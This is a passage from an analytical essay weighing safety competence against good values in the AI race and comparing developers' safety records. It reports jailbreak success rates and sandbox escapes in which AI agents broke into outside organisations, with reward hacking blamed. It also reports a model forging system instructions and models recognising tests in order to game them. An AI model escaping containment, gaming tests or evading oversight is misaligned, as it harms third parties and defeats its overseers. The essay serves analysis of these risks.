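The effect of racing also depends on which test is used. Suppose racing raises the democracy's chance of winning from 60% to 90% and, implausibly, adds no danger of its own. On the values test, the expected worth of the outcome rises from 0.60 to 0.675. On the survival test, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 78% to 72%, because racing makes the less careful side more likely to win.

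### Why multiply?

MacAskill (2025) uses a similar formula in *Better Futures*, but applies it to the whole world instead of a single winner. In a supplement with Philip Trammell, he multiplies Surviving, the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, by Flourishing, the expected value of the future if it does. He sets aside whether a great future also requires a just or legitimate process, and the formula here leaves that out too.

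It makes sense to multiply safety competence by good values because each is useless without the other. A government may want to share the benefits of AI with everyone, but if its AI doesn't obey it, its wishes have no effect. A competent winner without good values can achieve its aims, even harmful ones. If we added the factors instead, a well-meaning but hopelessly careless actor would get credit for a good future it had no chance of bringing about.

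Improving one factor therefore does more good when the other is high. Cutting the risk by ten percentage points adds 0.10 to the worth of the democracy's win but only 0.05 to the autocracy's.

*g* has to be an average over the futures in which the actor avoids a catastrophe, and those aren't a random sample of all futures. In an example from MacAskill and Trammell, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future is worth 19% of the best feasible one. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. The average across all futures is 10%, but the average across futures without a catastrophe is about 12%, because the well-run world is more likely to avoid one.

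People who prevent a catastrophe have the opposite problem. If the catastrophe would have happened without them, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, and the future they have saved is worth only 1.9% on average. This could also apply to an actor that needs outside help to make its AI safe. The help may be worth giving, but a government that can't manage its laboratories may govern badly in other ways too.

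Some traits improve both factors. MacAskill wants the people in charge to be cooperative, humble, morally serious and emotionally stable, and points out that the quality of their decisions could affect the risks from AI takeover and new bioweapons, as well as how good the future is if we survive. A leader who listens to critics is more likely to hear that a system is unsafe and to notice that a policy is unjust.

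When several challenges must all go right, one decision-maker could be better than many, even if that person did somewhat worse on each challenge. Suppose there are two challenges, each with a 50% chance of going right. If different people handle them, both go right 25% of the time. If one person handles both, and is either good at everything or bad at everything, both go right 50% of the time. With five challenges, each scored at random between 0 and 1, MacAskill calculates that perfect correlation between the scores raises their expected product from 1/32 to 1/6. But in the two-challenge example, the chance that everything goes wrong also doubles, from 25% to 50%. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but wants people to treat it with care, given the terrible record of centralised power.

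### Which factor differs more between winners?

The relative value of two wins is the ratio of the winners' chances of avoiding a catastrophe times the ratio of how good their futures would be (*g*). In the main example, the autocracy is about 1.3 times as likely to avoid a catastrophe, but the democracy's future is twice as good. The winner with the larger advantage has the more valuable win, which here is the democracy.

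MacAskill thinks humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving future will be worth less than 10% of the best feasible one. On those numbers, a perfectly safe winner would be at most 1.25 times as good as a typical one, while a winner with perfect values could be more than ten times as good. The second figure is an upper limit because it assumes perfect values, and the gap between real candidates may be far smaller. If a surviving future were worth 6% of the best feasible one under an American winner and 5% under a Chinese winner, the American future would be only 1.2 times as good.

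For someone more pessimistic about alignment, differences in safety can matter more. If a typical winner had a 95% risk of causing a catastrophe, one with a 50% risk would be ten times as likely to avoid it, and so ten times as good even with the same values.

### When a competent rival is worse

If *g* is negative, competence makes things worse, because an accident is less likely to cut short a future worse than extinction. A careful regime with *g* at −0.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe scores −0.45. If its risk were 55%, it would score about −0.23.

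Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as the worst future, but in a footnote to his Cold Takes essay he allows an exception if power goes to people who deliberately inflict suffering. MacAskill and Trammell have to assume that Flourishing is positive, since otherwise raising the chance of survival would do harm. They also mention that it could be positive on average but negative in precisely the worlds where somebody averts a catastrophe, because dangerous worlds may also have more threats and suffering.

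If a rival's future would be better than extinction, the preferred actor should want to share everything it knows about keeping AI under control with that rival. Amodei's willingness to let DeepSeek copy Anthropic's safety methods fits this reasoning.

Someone who thinks *g* is negative might want to keep those safety methods secret, but secrecy could backfire. A careless rival can cause a catastrophe without winning the race, for instance by losing control of a system slightly weaker than the leader's, and that would destroy the good future too. Secrecy about safety makes sense only if the rival is likely to win, its win would be worse than extinction, and its accidents wouldn't prevent a better outcome. Few people who worry about China would accept all three conditions.

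### If nobody can control it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue against caring who wins with the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, their main claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, threatening humanity's survival. Their publisher, Penguin, says they call for an immediate halt to its development. Khan's *Nate Soares*, a podcast episode about the book, uses their phrase "suicide race".

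In the formula, their claim is that *d* is close to 100% for everyone. At exactly 100%, every win is worth 0 and *g* makes no difference. At 95%, the democracy's win is worth 0.05 and the autocracy's 0.025. The democracy's win is still worth twice as much, but the difference is only 0.025. If holding back carries a 95% risk, raising the preferred actor's chance of winning from 60% to 90% justifies less than one extra percentage point of risk.

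When racing carries a 95% risk, campaigning for a halt can be the better choice even if the campaign will probably fail. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success, and success would give researchers time to cut the risk to 10%. If the preferred actor would win 60% of the time whether or not the campaign succeeds, campaigning is worth about 0.11. Racing is worth less than 0.05, even with a 90% chance of winning.

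Who wins can still matter when the risk is the same for every winner, although people sometimes use this weaker claim to argue that it doesn't. If both countries had a 50% risk, the democracy's win would be worth 0.50 and the autocracy's 0.25, so values would be the only reason to prefer either of them. When the risk is equal, who wins is irrelevant only if the risk is also overwhelming or the winners' values are also equal.

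A commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* says that someone who prefers an American win for the sake of survival must believe that superintelligence built with current methods can be controlled, that controlling it takes a nontrivial amount of time or money, and that American developers are much more likely than Chinese ones to spend it. The commenter finds the last belief reasonable but thinks control is unlikely to be possible at all.

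Safety competence affects the outcome only if control is hard but achievable. If control is impossible, careful and careless developers both fail, and if it is easy, both succeed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that control is impossible, a 50% chance that it is easy, and a 30% chance that it is hard but achievable. In the last case, a careful developer fails 10% of the time and a careless one 60%. The careful developer's overall risk is then 23% and the careless one's is 38%, so a 50-point difference in the hard case becomes a 15-point difference overall. Comparing developers' safety practices therefore tends to overstate the difference in their overall risk.

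### If alignment will probably work

Anyone who expects most developers to succeed at alignment has more reason to care about the winner's values. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AI of roughly human ability could do the research needed to align superintelligence. In its example, 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each working at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. A few months could therefore produce far more than the field has produced so far.

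The essay concedes that these systems would face a problem in some ways harder than ours, because they would have to align a superintelligence, while we have to align AI that isn't much smarter than we are. It is also unclear how anyone would know that the AI researchers were trustworthy. Still, Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also considers the book's case unproven. Yudkowsky has been this pessimistic for years. Kraus recalls that in 2022 Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as his institute's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

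Even if the reply is right, safety competence would still matter. A company with 10,000 tireless researchers could assign them to alignment or to building a more powerful model, and in a close race it would be tempted to choose the model. The optimistic plan works only if the winner is willing to use those researchers for safety.

Even if the winner succeeds at alignment, its values might not matter much. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that after a singularity, an extreme acceleration of progress, most present-day reasons to prefer one leader over another would be obsolete. For example, Joe Biden couldn't overregulate small businesses if there weren't any, and there would be enough star systems for everyone to build a private utopia.

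If that is right, *g* is high for almost any human winner, and competence should decide whom to support. The argument is weakest for rulers who enjoy cruelty or want everyone to share their religion, because abundance wouldn't make them more tolerant. It also assumes that a future in which everyone has what they want is close to the best possible. MacAskill suspects it may not be, and thinks the gap between today's world and an ordinary idea of utopia might be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best futures we could reach. A winner who provided private star systems but never reconsidered its moral views could then have a low *g*, even if everyone were satisfied.

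Aschenbrenner avoids the choice by arguing that a democracy is better on both counts. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that democracies have better values and that a healthy lead would give them a margin of error during the intelligence explosion, whereas a tight race would force everyone to throw caution aside. Suppose a democracy with a comfortable lead has a 10% risk and *g* of 1, and an autocracy that wins a close race has a 30% risk and *g* of 0.5. The democracy's win is worth 0.90 and the autocracy's 0.35, so the democracy does better on both the survival and values tests.

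But safety in this argument depends on the size of the lead, so an autocracy with a two-year lead would have the same margin of error as a democracy with the same lead. The argument favors the United States because it is already ahead. That reason no longer holds if the methods used to stay ahead make the country less careful.

Bad values can even give a winner an incentive to be careful. A dictator who wants to rule forever has good reason to fear an AI that might not obey, and can stop a project without persuading shareholders or voters. But people who work for dictators often hide bad news. Soviet officials kept design flaws in the Chernobyl reactor from the people who operated it. Even a regime determined to keep control of its AI might therefore be slow to learn that it had lost it.

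### Which is easier to judge?

Safety competence is easier to judge than good values before anyone has won. Outsiders can ask how well a developer protects its models from theft, what its safety tests found, and whether it ever delayed a product because of the results. This evidence is imperfect, since methods that work on today's systems might fail on much more capable ones. But any company can say it wants to benefit humanity, and nobody can test that claim until the company is powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

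MacAskill gives reasons to doubt even our own sincere good intentions. People who gain power can give in to temptation, surround themselves with flatterers, or change their goals. They may also have been wrong about their motives from the start, since believing that you would use power well helps you get it. For a while, someone who seeks power to do good behaves just like someone who seeks it for selfish reasons.

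Safety competence and good values can both fail under pressure, but probably at different times. Carelessness is most tempting during a race. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the same teams take fewer precautions when they mind losing more. A good safety record from a calm period is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave in a close finish. Values are most at risk after the win, when rivals, voters and courts may no longer be able to hold the winner to them.

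The less careful a winner is, the surer we need to be of its values. Suppose a careful autocracy has a 10% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.5 if it avoids one, while a less careful democracy's future is worth 1 if it keeps its values and 0.5 if it doesn't. Counting a catastrophe as worth 0, a democracy with a 30% risk is still the better winner if it has more than about a 29% chance of keeping its values. With a 50% risk, that chance has to be above 80%. A large safety disadvantage is acceptable only in a winner whose values we can trust, and that trust is hard to justify.

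For companies in the same country, this favors choosing by competence. They face the same laws and make similar promises, so there is little evidence that their *g*s differ much. Outsiders have more to go on with countries, because they can observe whether a country has a free press or independent courts instead of relying on its promises. Those institutions are some evidence of what a country would do with advanced AI, as long as they survive after the country wins.

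Another advantage of competence as a goal is that rivals can share it. As long as each side prefers the other's win to extinction, both benefit if the other's AI stays under control, but they can't both have their own values in charge. MacAskill argues that people tend to succeed more when they try to enlarge the pie than when they try to get a bigger slice for their own values, partly because others will help with the first and resist the second. He doesn't think this settles the matter, since abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage spent decades building influence for their own values, and the world is better for it.

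## Are some developers measurably safer than others?

Anyone who chooses a winner by the survival test needs evidence that some developers are more competent at safety than others. Researchers have graded companies' safety practices, tried to get their models to help with crimes, and counted the safety results the companies publish. In 2026, AI systems also attacked real organisations while their developers were testing the systems.

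### Grades for companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and five of the companies also answered a survey. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area grades on the US grade-point scale, from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

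| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | D- | F |
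| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F | F |

The last column comes closest to measuring safety competence, because it grades each company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+.

If we count Google DeepMind as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. That gap of about one point is half the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American. Z.ai and Alibaba also scored higher than Meta and xAI on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and military use. An American winner could therefore be the company with the best grade or one with an F.

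The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute says it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their models from theft, which matters a lot in a race, so the institute couldn't judge it. A company could also lose marks for not answering the institute's own survey, or for not endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, without its AI being any more dangerous. Mistral, a French company that lets people download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit the way it develops them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

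### How easily do models help criminals?

Testing a model directly avoids some of these problems. The figures that supporters of an American lead often cite come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safety training. The American reference models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with.

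Anthropic cites the 94% and 8% figures in its argument for keeping America ahead, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". Both had reasons to welcome them, but a large gap measured by a technical agency is still evidence.

The gap is harder to interpret. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A company that runs its own model can add filters that screen requests and answers, but a downloaded model comes without them. The test was a fair measure of what criminals could do with DeepSeek's models, since they can download them too. It is weaker evidence of whether DeepSeek could control a powerful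 model that it kept to itself. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also free to download, so openness may not explain the whole gap.

Newer results vary more. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers sent the model 30 malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 public methods for hijacking an agent worked on it. But it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. The American models again had their companies' filters, while GLM-5.2 had none. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs an open model can remove its refusals, so testing with prompts alone gives a lower bound on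 how easily people can misuse it.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have improved as much. The research group FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but low-skill attackers still got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged.

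American safeguards fail too, although beating them can take more skill. Experts at the British institute AISI found a single jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 produce prohibited content for every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

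These tests measure only one kind of safety. A jailbroken model obeys a user it should have refused. Loss of control is nearly the opposite problem, in which a system stops doing what anyone wants. The newest ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), also measures refusals, scoring models on whether they refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. This helps a business choose a chatbot, but a developer could get a perfect score without knowing how to control a system much smarter than its staff.

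### Who publishes safety tests?

Another way to compare developers is by the safety results they publish. Anthropic says that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a later, larger count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 model releases by nine big Chinese companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found specific safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis counted different sizes and versions of a model separately and didn't apply a main model's results to its variants, which lowers the percentage for companies that release many variants. It also warns that a missing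 result doesn't prove that the company ran no test. Without a count of American releases by the same rules, we can't tell from the 3.6% how far behind Chinese companies are.

Chinese companies answer more to regulators than to the public. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a scheme in which companies register their models with CAICT, a government research institute, which tests them, issues certificates and publicises the results. On September 14, 2026, a national standards committee published a new version of China's AI safety framework. According to Arab48, the framework warns that models might obtain resources without permission, deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities, dangers that also worry American researchers.

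Some Chinese organisations go further. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the research firm Concordia AI have published a detailed process for managing risks from the most advanced models. Concordia also runs a public monitor of these risks. In August 2026 its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Yi Zeng, director of a safety institute under the Beijing city government, was one of seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. In September he argued in a newspaper for Communist Party officials that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until they can guarantee control over it.

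Good frameworks don't necessarily change what companies do. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries made voluntary safety commitments, including a promise to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy. The 2026 index found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and concluded that the first two companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but it created no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China. The China Media Project, which is sceptical of official Chinese claims, thinks that groups such as Concordia amplify Beijing's promises and that outsiders should judge China by its unresolved safety failures.

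The evidence that Chinese companies tell the public less is fairly strong. There is much less evidence about what they do in private, and the index can't fully verify American companies' private practices either.

### When AI systems attacked real organisations

Developers test AI agents in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet and the rest of their computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of one during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, they did this through an internal tool for installing software, which had permission to use the internet. OpenAI blamed much of this on reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to get a high score on a task.

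OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives the incident's dates. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covers a similar case at Anthropic. UK AISI also had an incident while testing American models on a hacking challenge. The table compares these cases with what Chinese companies have reported.

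| Whose systems | What happened | Who disclosed it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11–13, during OpenAI's own test | Hugging Face, and later OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible |
| Anthropic | Three models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | Anthropic | July 30, when the earliest tests were about three months old |
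| Anthropic and OpenAI | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of UK AISI's test | UK AISI | UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai | Agents went online to look for answers, including on the code-sharing site GitHub. The companies reported no attack on an outside organisation | The companies | In technical papers about their models |

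OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest grades in the safety index, whose evidence ends before these disclosures. The disclosures don't show that they are less safe than the companies graded below them. Models that are better at hacking have more ways out of a sandbox, and a developer whose models can't break into anything will have a clean record even if it takes few precautions. American models are better at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17.

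We can't rank the two American companies from the incidents either. In UK AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's misuse filters turned off, took two. But this was one challenge, and a model that attempts it more often has more chances to misbehave. It is also hard to separate a company's share of the blame from the tester's, since a safe sandbox should contain a badly behaved agent.

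Chinese companies have the same underlying problem. DeepSeek reported that its model reached GitHub by other routes after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. In a test by a unit of Alibaba, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more likely to try to leave its sandbox than models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Alibaba itself. Alibaba competes with the other three companies, and its researchers didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded. Colville has seen no evidence, from the companies or outside testers, that a Chinese model has escaped a properly secured sandbox or harmed somebody else's systems during testing.

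How reassuring that is depends on whether we would have heard about such incidents. Neither America nor China generally requires companies to tell the public about them, although China requires companies to report serious ones to the authorities. In OpenAI's case the public learned of the breach from the victim, and Colville thinks that in China neither the victim nor the developer could be relied on to speak up. Z.ai once kept a public list of software flaws its model had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* argues that China takes AI risk seriously, but its discussion of COVID-19 suggests that Beijing would keep quiet about a major AI incident too.

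Suppose you initially thought there was a 50% chance that a Chinese company's agents had attacked an outsider this year. Hearing nothing should lower your estimate to about 9% if such an attack would become public 90% of the time, but only to about 44% if it would become public 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the second case seems closer to the truth.

### Can anyone measure control?

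The incidents are more relevant to catastrophe than jailbreaks are, because the agents did things nobody had asked for. But people could still shut these systems down once they noticed the problem. Some causes were ordinary mistakes that a developer can fix, such as a misconfigured test. Fixing them doesn't show that the developer could control a system that hides its intentions or understands the company's security better than its engineers do.

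Testing may also become less reliable as models improve, because a model that recognises a test could behave well only while being tested. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, measured how often models recognise tests. Chinese models went from almost never doing so to nearly matching American ones within a few months, according to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at nearly 80%. Neo Research's co-founder thinks Western companies have done more research on this problem. The company with the best safety grade may therefore have the best chance of solving it, but its test results may also be the hardest to trust.

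No index measures whether a developer could control a far stronger system, because nobody has such a system to test. The existential safety grades are the closest substitute, but they are experts' opinions of developers' plans and early research.

Better safety grades for American companies support racing only if they reflect a difference in risk large enough to outweigh the danger that racing adds. Suppose racing raises the chance of an American win from 60% to 90%, but adds five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe whoever wins. Racing then lowers the overall risk only if a Chinese winner would be at least 17 points more likely to cause a catastrophe than an American one. The published evidence gives some reason to think that the leading American companies are more careful than DeepSeek, but it doesn't establish a difference of 17 points. The difference would also have to hold for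 whichever American company won, and xAI's overall score is lower than Z.ai's or Alibaba's.

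## Should a safety-focused company race to stay at the frontier?

Anthropic has the highest safety grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, but that grade is only a C+, and its models have attacked outside organisations during tests. It also builds some of the most capable AI in the world. Its leaders think a safety-focused company should do this because others will build powerful AI anyway, and careful developers should be at the front. Their main claim is that this makes a catastrophe less likely, so the survival test applies.

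### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can look inside them, and whether they are willing to hold one back. Many companies can build powerful AI, so he wants Anthropic to make the others more careful too.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods that a careful company publishes. Its reputation attracts talented people, which gives competitors a reason to match it, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

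Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes this but sees a possible flaw. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about.

A company with strong models can also study them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. He was building a version of the company's model Claude with a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether standard training would remove that goal. The experiment needed a capable model that researchers could retrain, but not necessarily the best one.

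Amodei denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he thinks the strategy works better for the leading company, and he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Companies founded to be the better winner

OpenAI, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped found at the end of 2015, began with a similar argument. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

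In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating for policy and safety would not be enough. Anthropic makes much the same case for staying at the frontier.

According to Vox, all seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs* reports that they left over safety concerns and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI two years later. xAI got an F in the safety index, so being founded as an alternative to OpenAI is weak evidence that a company is safer.

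The founders of a new company may be right in their criticisms of the company they left, but they still add a competitor. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra team can raise the risk of disaster. The model gives every team the same motives, so it can't show what happens when the newcomer cares more about safety.

A company's founding purpose can also weaken over time. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version doesn't mention safety. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal, and its website still mentions safety.

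### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the help OpenAI promises in its Charter, but the promise doesn't oblige OpenAI to agree. The Charter doesn't appoint an outsider to judge whether another project is safety-conscious or how close it is to AGI. Two companies could make the same promise and each wait for the other to step aside, because each thought it was the careful one.

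OpenAI has played the promise down without clearly withdrawing it. In April 2026 Euronews reported that the company's new principles leave it out. Altman had recently written that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, seems to count the promise among those that survived the restructuring. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever considered acting on the promise.

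### Have rivals copied Anthropic?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Amodei's theory predicts this, although governments were also pressing companies for safety plans.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had started to receive this access.

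Under the terms reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees can see nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except users' data, legal material and information about how the company designs its models. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't block this, but it can have METR black out confidential information in a few categories agreed in advance. Mowshowitz thinks neither company is providing the full access it promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

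OpenAI also had its own reasons to let evaluators in. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and METR had already investigated the incident. Later in September, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that promised outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei's pledge probably sped up OpenAI's decision, but it is hard to say by how much.

A company gives up relatively little by adopting frameworks and using evaluators, but far more by stopping work on a model while rivals continue. Anthropic has become less willing to set an example by stopping.

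### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026.

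Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

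Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. One applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

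Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk. The delay would last until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

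Anthropic's policy does not commit it to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic would also judge for itself how far ahead it is. A company that promises more caution when it is ahead than when it is level comes close to racing, as defined here, even if reluctantly.

The new policy does make it harder to use this argument quietly. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain its comparison with them in a public risk report. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

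In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change to the company's policy defends it. The employee writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee concedes that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. A commenter replied that if the pledge had depended on other companies all along, Anthropic could have written that, and called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one massive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and says that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

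Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge also weakens its case for being at the frontier. If rivals follow a leading company's example, a pause by Anthropic might have persuaded some of them to slow down. If they would have ignored it, Anthropic has less influence than the race to the top requires. Rivals could follow Anthropic's example and still ignore a pause if they copy only the precautions that require little sacrifice, and the evidence so far fits that. But then the race to the top would have the least effect when safety required a company to slow down.

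### Does another careful company make things safer?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 30% without the careful company. The company has a 25% chance of reaching advanced AI first, and the risk would be 15% if it did. The table shows the overall risk for different effects the company might have on its rivals.

| Effect of the careful company on its rivals | Rivals' risk | Overall risk |
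|---|---|---|
| They copy some of its precautions | 25% | 23% |
| None | 30% | 26% |
| They hurry to keep up | 40% | 34% |

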